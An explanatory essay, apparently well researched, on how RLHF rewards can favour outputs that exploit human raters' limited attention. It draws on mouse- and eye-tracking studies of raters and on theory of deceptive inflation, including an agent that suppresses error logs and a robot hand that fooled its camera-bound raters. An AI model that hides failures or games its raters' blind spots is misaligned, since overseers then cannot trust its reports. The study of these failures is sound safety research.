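# Whether AI outputs can exploit the limited attention of human raters

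## How a quick human judgement becomes a training reward

Developers train AI chat assistants partly on human opinion. People called raters compare or score a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards whatever they favoured. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a second model predicts people will rate highly. Raters often decide quickly, and the answer they pick in a minute is not always the one they would pick after an hour of checking. Training may therefore push models towards outputs that look good to a hurried reader, or whose mistakes are where a hurried reader doesn't look.

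Suppose a rater has one minute to compare two answers to the question "What will a $20,000 loan at 6% a year over five years cost me each month?" Answer A has a heading, bullet points and a bold final figure of $433.33. Answer B is two plain sentences that end in $386.66. Both figures look plausible, and A looks like more work went into it, so the rater picks A. But A is wrong because it charges interest on the full $20,000 for all five years, even though the borrower pays down the debt each month. It puts the total interest at $6,000, when the true amount is about $3,200. The rater could have found the mistake with an online loan calculator in another minute or two.

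### From the click to the reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the policy (the model in training) against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for each stage in the training of InstructGPT, which the company OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked outputs, four to nine at a time, for prompts from a set of some 33,000. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine outputs yields 36 comparisons like the one about the loan. In the last stage, the policy answered prompts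 from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, but between rounds the reward depends on judgements people have already made.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Clicks are not numbers, so something has to connect the two, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

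P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. If the two loan answers start with equal scores, the loss on that pair is 0.69, and raising A two points above B reduces it to 0.13. Training therefore raises A's score and the reward for any feature of A that recurs in other answers raters chose.

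*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that the Bradley-Terry model assumes each item has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. This assumption does little harm when raters make random mistakes. But if they pick the tidier of two equally good answers 73 times in 100, the best fit adds a full point of reward for tidiness, because the data record which answer they chose but not why.

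The last stage trains the policy to raise r, with a brake. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit, and used this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an output ten times as likely, the penalty on it is 2.3β. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and to keep its outputs similar to the text on which they had trained the reward model. But the penalty depends only on how much the probabilities have changed, so it is the same for a shift towards well-presented errors as for an equal shift towards accuracy.

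### True quality, the human rating and the training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that "reward" could mean. True quality, which the paper calls "oracle reward", is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. Establishing it takes experts with no time limit, or a complete test. The human rating is the judgement of one person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human rating, usually a reward model, used because a policy produces too many outputs in training for people to read them all.

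The gap between true quality and the human rating comes from the rater. Experiments by Wen and colleagues give an idea of its size. In one task, raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words), whereas three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. In another task, raters judged computer programs. The benchmark checked each program with 34 tests on average, while raters in a pilot study wrote 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

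The gap between the human rating and the training reward has a different cause. A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else. It does this fairly well on ordinary outputs. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues fitted predicted their raters' choices 72% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. But a reward model can favor a trait more strongly than people do, as Stiennon and colleagues found with length. They had raters improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version in 76% of cases, while the reward model scored it higher in only 63%.

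Optimisation widens this gap. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of their reward model to train a series of policies under weaker and weaker penalties, then asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even as the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Raising the measured reward without raising true quality is called reward hacking.

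Reward hacking can take place in either gap. If an output fools only the reward model, a person who reads it will see that it is bad and can reject it. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser that was trained on an automatic word-overlap score and came to write barely readable text. An output that also fools the rater gets past that safeguard. They argue that the policy should find such outputs harder to arrive at, because it receives only the training reward and never the human rating, so a trick that raises the reward must also work on the rater. This is plausible because the reward model learned from the raters. If confident rhetoric sways them, the reward model will probably score it highly, and a policy that exploits the score will learn to write in a way that sways people too.

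High agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they may all make the same mistake. Two people who both skip the arithmetic can agree that answer A is better even when it is wrong. Casper and colleagues note that raters' mistakes can be correlated and that developers usually also evaluate the finished policy by human approval, so the same mistake can go unnoticed in both training and testing.

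One could object that "true quality" assumes a standard above the rater. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of what raters are for, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how a system should behave. If raters have that authority, their verdict partly makes an output right, so it is odd to call the verdict mistaken. The objection has some force for questions of taste or offensiveness, but none for the loan example. Even where raters do have authority, a choice they would take back after reading the whole answer is a poor expression of it.

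### What counts as inattention

Attention is a vague word, but an experimenter can measure three parts of it: how much time the rater spends, how much of the text the rater reads, and how many checks the rater makes, such as running a program, redoing a sum or opening a cited source. These come apart. Someone can spend ten minutes on a program, read every line and never run it. (What raters do in practice is the subject of the next section.)

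Catching a rater's attention is also different from earning approval, if approval means the choice the rater would stand by after a careful check. The bullet points and bold figure in answer A are a surface cue, a feature visible at a glance that a rater may take as a sign of quality. They make the answer look careful. The interest calculation is an unchecked flaw, an error in a part of the output that raters seldom examine. It doesn't count against the answer because the rater doesn't notice it, and a rater told to ignore formatting would still have missed it.

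In their survey, Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters watched two-dimensional images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned, without anyone intending it, to move the hand between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because raters without a side view could not tell the difference. They add that even when all the information is available, limits on "time, attention, or care" can produce "effective partial observability". A rater who skips a paragraph is in much the same position as one who lacks a side view.

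Casper and colleagues trace such lapses to boredom, fading concentration, time pressure and human biases. Raters paid a fixed sum per example also have a reason to cut corners, and some have a chatbot do the work. The researchers class these problems as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them, though never remove them entirely. They class another problem as fundamental: "humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed". The inattention discussed here falls somewhere between the two categories. More time or a second reader can easily fix a single lapse, but it is much less clear that this still works after thousands of updates, which can train the policy to exploit whatever the second reader also skips.

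Two related problems, sycophancy and raters' lack of expertise, can look like inattention. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If the person asking about the loan had said that lenders always charge interest on the original sum, and the answer agreed, a rater with the same belief might read every word and approve. If the question had been whether two drugs are safe to take together, a rater without medical training might study the answer for an hour and still not know whether it was right. Casper and colleagues cite a study of summaries in which people missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. A rough way to distinguish these problems from inattention is to give the same rater more time and the means to check, then see whether the verdict changes. The test is imperfect because a rater with enough time may also look up a false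 belief or learn a little pharmacology.

### What the evidence has to settle

The suspicion that models exploit hurried raters bundles together three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Outputs exploit the reward model. The score goes up and true quality does not.
2. The exploit also works on people. Raters approve of more outputs without the outputs being any better, or accept a larger share of the wrong ones.
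3. This happens in ordinary training, with no one setting out to produce it.

The Reddit summaries produced by over-training support the claim about reward models but count against the claim about people, because in that case the raters noticed the decline. The claim about ordinary training needs its own evidence because, as Wen and colleagues point out, much of the earlier work on models that mislead induced the behaviour on purpose. Researchers told a model to deceive, fine-tuned it on bad conduct, or built a reward that was meant to be hacked. These experiments show that a model can mislead people, but not whether a developer who uses standard data, prompts and rewards will get the same result by accident.

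### Human ratings in 2026

Developers still use human ratings. Coyne calls RLHF "currently the dominant" way to fine-tune language models on human preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend on it heavily but disclose little about how they do it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, the developer Anthropic states that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and says that chats on which users have clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may be used in training. The summary does not give the share of the preference data that came from people.

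Direct preference optimisation, which Coyne describes as increasingly popular, trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers themselves, without a separate reward model. It keeps the σ of the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r with the policy's own change in probabilities, so a careless click affects the policy more directly. A bigger change is to have an AI model compare the answers. Coyne calls this a major new trend, but AI graders have their own weaknesses.

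Much of the appeal of AI-labelled data is its low cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put a human-labelled comparison at about $1.30 and one that AI models had both written and labelled at one to two cents. They then trained three small open models on equal budgets of each kind. AI-labelled data did as well or better at every matched budget. For general helpfulness, human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models; for summaries it never did. These results came from an AI judge, which might favour AI labels, although on a small sample it agreed with two human readers about as often as they agreed with each other. The price of a human label also limits the attention that goes into it. At a wage of $15 an hour, $1.30 buys about five minutes, which have to cover everything the worker does for that example.

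## What raters read and how long they take

A few researchers have directly recorded what raters look at in those few minutes. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded 300 people across 1,000 comparisons, with three people judging each pair, and released the recordings as a dataset called PreferRead.

### Tracking raters with a mouse

The raters saw a prompt and two responses, all blurred. Moving the mouse over a passage made it legible, so the pointer's path roughly recorded what each person read and for how long. The instructions were to read as normally as possible, and to read both responses carefully before deciding which was more helpful. The pairs came from a public 2022 dataset of chatbot conversations, and the responses averaged about 136 words.

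A word counted as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters read 59% of the words in the prompts and 55% of those in the responses. People normally pass over words like "a" and "the" without stopping, so raters missed less than 45% of the responses' content. But the skipped words clustered near the ends of responses, with very few at the beginning, whereas small words occur throughout a text.

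Raters also skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.71 on average) than in the one they chose (15.63). Coverage of 55% would leave about 60 words unread in a typical response, so these counts presumably include only words that the pointer hardly touched. De Langis and colleagues interpret the difference to mean that raters often notice early that one response is worse and stop reading it. That is a sensible way to save time, and it does no harm if the response really is worse. But raters can miss a strong ending that would have changed their choice. They can also miss a mistake in the last lines of the response they choose, because they read that part least.

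In 54% of trials, raters went back to something they had already read. They most often re-read the response they ended up choosing (38.4% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the rejected one). Among those who re-read anything, 74% finished on their chosen response. They may have been checking their choice before submitting, or they may have come to favour whichever response they looked at last.

Raters can spend a long time on a passage and still judge it badly. When a prompt asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties, one response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digressed to claim that people use mayonnaise as a weapon. One rater spent a long time on the weapon claim, then chose the response that contained it.

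PreferRead is a limited guide to how raters work today. Its responses are short and come from an older generation of chatbots, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, so it can't show how far people read into an 800-word answer with headings and a table. The interface, which makes only a small window of text legible, is also unnatural and could have made raters skip more or less than usual. Of the 20 pilot participants who commented on it, eight were positive and seven disliked it, mainly because it slowed them down. Some felt that the small window helped them focus.

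### Why agreement is not accuracy

Raters who read less did not disagree more. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%, a difference well within chance. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality. But they measure quality by agreement, and raters can agree because they skipped the same text, as in the loan example.

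Suppose an answer about cleaning a bathroom is excellent until its last sentence, which recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Raters who read that far will reject the answer, and the rest will approve it. If 80% stop sooner, then 80% of the verdicts will be wrong, yet two raters will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Adding raters makes the errors more frequent, since the majority of three will be wrong about 90% of the time. If nobody reads the ending, the raters will all agree on the wrong verdict. A developer who saw 68% agreement would have no reason to worry, since the PreferRead raters matched the original dataset's labels only 59% of the time.

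Raters who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word versus 315) and went back and forth between the two responses more often. This is most likely because people slow down when two responses are hard to tell apart, and are also more likely to disagree about them. A developer who discards comparisons on which raters disagree would then lose many of those that got the most thought.

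### What eye-tracking adds

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked reading with a laboratory eye-tracker instead of a mouse. The 24 participants, who all had at least a master's degree, read pairs of responses that averaged 58 words each. Even in texts this short, their eyes never settled on 51% of the words. That is close to the share in PreferRead, which suggests that much of the missing coverage there reflects ordinary reading rather than neglect. Where the skipped words fall is a stronger sign of neglect than how many there are.

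In their study, participants spent slightly more time per word reading rejected responses than preferred ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which seems to contradict PreferRead. But "rejected" refers to the original dataset's labels, so the participant may have preferred that response. Participants also had to rate each response before choosing between the two, so they had less to gain by stopping halfway through one.

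*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used the longer and more polished answers of recent chatbots, which neither earlier experiment did. Its models included DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Workers hired on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace picked topics they wanted to know more about, asked the models questions and rated the answers. Webcams and mouse movements gave a rough trace of where they were reading. On average, they paid the most attention to the early part of a response. They reached the end of a short response quickly and went back over it. With a long one, they spent more of their time near the beginning and made slower progress.

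Some workers read at a steady rate to the end, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the response at all. Chang and colleagues had already removed 24 of their original 83 workers, using summaries the workers wrote and checks on how much they had looked at. Without that filter, the share who barely read would presumably be higher.

Which parts of a response people miss also depends partly on the screen layout. When two responses were shown side by side, people read the left one faster. They focused on the opening words of the right response and the top middle of the left one.

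These reading traces also predicted the workers' choices better than the text did. Models given only the question and the two responses predicted the preferred one about 55% of the time, barely above chance, and adding gaze and mouse data raised this to 64%. Workers had to pick a response even when they couldn't tell which was right, and Chang and colleagues point out that the answers seldom contained errors that a person new to the topic would notice.

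### Minutes per comparison

Published times per comparison range from about one minute to seven. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed experienced annotators on an early and easy task, choosing between two summaries, each about 20 words long, of a Reddit post. The average was 61.5 seconds, and any two annotators agreed 70% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question took 419 seconds.

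For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each read 60 pairs of 450-word stories and scored them on six dimensions. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, but individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. Reading 900 words in 1.8 minutes requires a pace of 500 words a minute, even with no time spent scoring. The researchers kept the data from a very fast annotator, a professional reader whose pace was steady and whose scores did not skew the overall result. This suggests the annotator was consistent, but it again compares the scores with those of other raters rather than with a correct answer.

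Averages like these probably make the rating process look more careful than it is. Scheurer and colleagues counted only comparisons that took between 20 seconds and seven minutes, so they excluded any choice made in five seconds. The text-span experiment also dropped unusually short and long times. This is a reasonable way to remove coffee breaks, but it also removes rushed decisions. Even so, comparing outputs is fairly efficient. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), it took less time than scoring against a rubric and gave better results.

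### Deadlines, pay and fatigue

These timings come from research projects, while the evidence for commercial raters is mostly journalism and workers' own accounts. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed about 1,400 raters to work on Google's AI products. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian article based on interviews with ten of Google's AI trainers, who described tightening deadlines. About six months after one of them started, her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words, sometimes more.

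Fifteen minutes is much longer than the 61.5 seconds for a Reddit summary, but the work is different. If a task has two such responses totaling 1,000 words, reading them at 200 words a minute takes five minutes. Halving the time limit from 30 minutes to 15 therefore cuts the time for checking from 25 minutes to ten. If each response makes ten factual claims, that leaves 30 seconds per claim. A rater under this deadline can still read every word but has to cut back on checking, which eye tracking alone would not reveal.

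Time limits have been tighter in the past. Popular Science, in *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, relayed a Bloomberg report that people who rated Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes. The report does not show that three-minute limits are still normal.

Raters can earn more per hour by rushing, even without a timer. The PreferRead raters received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. Reading the responses alone would take around 15 minutes at average speed, so a typical reader earned at most about $12 an hour. Someone who read half as much could earn nearly twice that. Some workers also can't count on being paid for their time. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a worker in India who compared pairs of AI answers for the platform Outlier, about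 five hours a day for three days. Outlier suspended the account while the worker was waiting to be paid $20 to $30. The Nation reports that GlobalLogic raters who came through staffing agencies made about two-thirds of what their co-workers earned.

These reports show that some raters have strong reasons to hurry, but they don't measure how hurrying affects the labels. Raters who agree to talk to a journalist may also be unhappier than most. Raters on good hourly pay could easily behave differently from those on a flat fee, but a proper test would have to give both groups the same pairs and check their verdicts against known answers.

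Evidence on fatigue is thin as well. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At first they gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average, but by the sixth and seventh batches this had risen to 1.7 to 1.9. The pattern was clear for two of the three, whose long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. They seem to have been labelling without much thought, although labelling sentiment is a simpler job than comparing answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's changing state also distorts preference labels, and that the distortion carries over into the reward model.

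### Satisficing and unstable ratings

In survey research, satisficing means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of working out the best one, as someone may do near the end of a long questionnaire. A rater can do the same by picking the first response that looks good enough, or by settling for the first good-enough reason to prefer a response, such as a more direct opening, and not looking for others.

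Changing the order of the responses is a standard check for satisficing, because raters who take the first decent response will choose whichever one they see first too often. PreferRead randomised the positions and found no such bias. But the check would miss raters who settle for the first good-enough reason to prefer a response, since a more direct opening offers such a reason whichever side of the screen the response is on. Raters' habit of giving up on a response partway through fits this kind of satisficing well.

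Systematic inattention is a regular pattern in what raters skip or fail to check, such as the last paragraph or the sources. Random inattention means lapses that don't depend on the output, as when a phone call distracts the rater. Like other random mistakes, these lapses do comparatively little harm.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many ratings express a stable preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, though it contained nothing to overlook. The researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no real opinion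 but has to give one.

They then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences that the rater had constructed on the spot. For instance, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 the other, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Only four looked like cases where the rater had failed to carry out the task properly. In one of these, the chatbot had just repeated the prompt, and the rater gave it 47 one time and 1 the other. The researchers suspect that the 47 came from careless reading.

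These numbers don't carry over directly to comparisons. All 44 cases were inconsistent, so they show how the researchers explain instability, not how common it is. Raters can also drift on a 100-point scale more easily than they can reverse a choice between two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices are probably stable when one output is clearly better than the other.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this difference, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to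 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, the errors in unreliable ratings may not cancel out.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't think plain inattention explains these results, because the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and who are consistent on clear-cut items. That is good evidence against random clicking, but much weaker evidence against systematic inattention. An attention check can catch someone who isn't reading at all, but it will usually miss someone who carefully reads only the first half of every answer.

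## Why optimisation finds what raters do not check

The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object comes from early work by OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI explained in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that the policy started by moving at random, and that raters compared short video clips of its behaviour rather than written answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues presented the method as a way for non-experts to set goals that are hard to write as a formula.

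The raters judged the hand from one camera angle. In one clip, the hand must have strayed between the camera and the object, so it looked more like it was holding something than it did in the clip beside it. The rater picked that clip, the reward model gave that position a higher score, and the policy moved the hand there more often. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so this can happen without the policy intending to fool anyone or even having any notion of a rater.

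A policy also tries far more behaviours than anyone watches. For another task in the same work, a backflip, a person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. If some behaviour looks good on camera and is easier than the real task, the policy has many chances to find it by trial and error in that time.

OpenAI countered the robot hand's trick by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This worked because the researchers knew about the trick. Rechecking a robot hand takes seconds, but finding the one false sentence in a long answer can take much longer.

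### Random and systematic inattention

Some lapses give the policy nothing to exploit. Suppose a rater stops paying attention with probability ε and flips a coin, but otherwise chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. If A is better than B by Δ points, then:

P(A preferred) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε/2

If A leads by one point, an attentive rater picks it 73% of the time. This falls to 68% if the rater flips a coin in a fifth of comparisons, and to 62% if the rater does so in half of them. The formula is equivalent to P − ½ = (1 − ε)(σ(Δ) − ½), so inattention shrinks A's margin over 50% but never reverses it. The margin reaches zero only if the rater flips a coin every time.

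A reward model that doesn't account for the coin flips will underestimate quality differences. From a 68% preference, it infers a lead of 0.78 points instead of one. When ε is 0.2, it can't infer a lead of more than about 2.2 points, because even a perfect answer loses to a terrible one in a tenth of comparisons. The developer needs more comparisons to detect small differences, but the policy still earns more reward for better answers.

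Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the effect of random labelling errors. They used a large reward model in place of human raters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and had them choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. When random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, the quality of the chosen answers still improved with more data and followed the same type of curve, though the fit was slightly looser. This was a fairly gentle test, because the noise mostly changes labels on pairs that are close in quality.

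Their proof helps to explain why. In it, each answer in a set is compared with every other, and the answers are ranked by the share of comparisons they win. An answer may lose a few comparisons by chance, but as the set grows, the luck averages out and the top-ranked answer gets arbitrarily close in quality to the true best.

This averaging fails if raters keep missing the same things. Suppose they catch an error in the first half of an answer with probability 0.6 and one in the second half with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the direction fits the mouse-tracking study in which raters mostly skipped words near the ends of responses. Answer A has one early error, and answer B has three equally serious late ones. On average, the rater detects 0.6 errors in A and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 in B. If the rater prefers the answer with fewer detected errors and flips a coin when there is a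 tie, B wins 66% of the time, even though it is the worse answer.

As with the bleach-and-ammonia answer, adding raters doesn't help. A reward model fitted to many such comparisons learns the raters' habits accurately, so it scores B about 0.65 points above A.

An early error now reduces the policy's expected reward six times as much as a late one. Swapping one early error for as many as five late ones therefore lowers the expected number of detected errors. Training doesn't always produce this trade, because late errors still reduce reward and a policy that can get both halves right earns more by doing so. The danger arises when accuracy in the second half competes with something raters reward more, for instance if the policy has limited effort to divide between the halves, or if an invented statistic near the end makes the answer look thorough.

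### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of training on judgements by people with incomplete information. The rater in their model is otherwise close to ideal. The rater knows that some of what happened is hidden, considers what it might have been, and judges accordingly.

Let s be the full course of events during a task and G(s) its return, the total reward it deserves. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. From this the rater forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might lie behind the observation. The apparent return is the average over those possibilities:

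G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The rater chooses between two observations by the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of the true quality, G. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it recovers G_obs, up to a constant. It then trains the policy to maximise the average of G_obs instead of the average of G. Lang and colleagues call these averages J_obs, which measures how good a policy looks, and J, which measures how good it is.

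Raters can err in two directions. The overestimation error of s is the amount by which G_obs(s) exceeds G(s), or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the opposite case. Averaging these over everything a policy does gives the policy's own overestimation and underestimation errors, which Lang and colleagues use to define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy:

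- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy, and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the rater overrates it more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy, and a lower J. It leaves the rater with less reason to underrate it, but does worse work.

Their main theorem shows that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the policy that is. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both. The theorem assumes that the same events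 always produce the same observation. It extends to direct preference optimisation, so removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

One of the paper's examples shows how the incentive arises. An AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card, and the rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, which subtracts another point if the installation fails.

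Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 11 points in total, and the log shows it whether or not the agent suppressed errors. An openly logged failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but it leaves a log that mentions only the drivers, exactly as if the agent had stopped after installing them, which would be worth 1. If the rater thinks these two explanations are equally likely, the log looks as if it is worth −2. The agent's options then compare as follows:

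| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on the rater's choices therefore favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. The rater in this example already has a 50% suspicion of foul play, which is quite high, but training favours hiding errors until that suspicion exceeds five in six. When Lang and colleagues ran the example with a simulated rater, the trained policy hid its errors, and over a range of settings it switched to open logging where the theory predicted.

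High suspicion also causes problems. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure will rate stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so training favours a nearly hopeless attempt whose main benefit is to show that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A chatbot might similarly fill an answer with displays of care that make it less useful.

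If developers knew exactly what raters believe about the things they can't see, they could correct for those beliefs. In simulations, this correction led to the best policy in three of four cases. It failed in the case from the table because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of data on the rater's choices can show how differently the rater would value the two kinds of success.

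Lang and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so an agent can deceive a rater without wanting the rater to believe anything false. They also show that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves would infer hidden failures from short logs, and apparent and true value would coincide. Real raters lack this knowledge, and any earlier judgements in the training data reflect the behaviour of an earlier policy.

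### When the limit is time

The theory is about what raters can't see, and Lang and colleagues leave open how much of it applies to raters who could see everything but run out of time. The incentive is similar, since a policy can still gain by looking better than it is, but several assumptions change.

The theorem requires that the same answer always produce the same observation, but a hurried rater might read the last paragraph of one answer and skip it in the next. The example with early and late errors suggests that a policy can exploit a regular tendency as well as a fixed blind spot, but it is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

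Hurried raters may also be less suspicious than the rater in the theory. A rater can see that something might be missing from a suspiciously short log, but one who has read half of a good answer may assume the other half is equally good. In the CUDA example, a rater with no suspicion would mistake a hidden failure for a decision to stop, worth 1 point instead of −2. The apparent value of hiding errors would rise from 4.5 to 6, while its true value would stay at 3.

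The answer can also affect what a hurried rater reads. Headings and bold text draw attention, and extra paragraphs can push an error past the point where most people stop reading. A policy could therefore earn reward by directing raters' attention as well as by exploiting what they already ignore.

Time limits are in one respect less serious than a blocked camera. A rater whose only camera is blocked can't find an error by looking longer, but a hurried rater will sometimes catch an error late in an answer, and a developer can pay for a slower check of a few answers. Even a 10% detection rate creates some training pressure against an error. Whether that pressure is enough to remove the error depends on how much the policy gains by leaving it in and how strongly training selects for high scores.

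### What stronger selection does

The simplest way to select for high scores is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Sampling this way doesn't change the policy, so it shows what selection alone can do.

Suppose the quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. But one answer in 1,000 has a true quality of −1 and contains a trick that earns it a higher score than any ordinary answer. With n = 10, an answer with the trick is chosen only 1% of the time, and the average quality of the chosen answers is 1.5. With n = 100, it is chosen 10% of the time, but average quality still rises to 2.2 because there are more good answers to choose from. With n = 1,000, it is chosen 63% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.6.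 The policy hasn't learned anything and the trick is no more common than before, but a larger sample is more likely to include it.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it makes the model produce the trick more often. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this, but how much depends heavily on the penalty's strength, β. Suppose all ordinary answers score the same and the trick scores one point more. In the policy that best balances reward against penalty, the odds of the trick are its original odds multiplied by e^(1/β). If the trick starts at one answer in 1,000, it rises to 13% of answers when β is 0.2 and 96% when β is 0.1.

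Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in detail. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then used the smaller models to select answers or train policies, and scored the results with the gold model to see how much they had improved by its standard.

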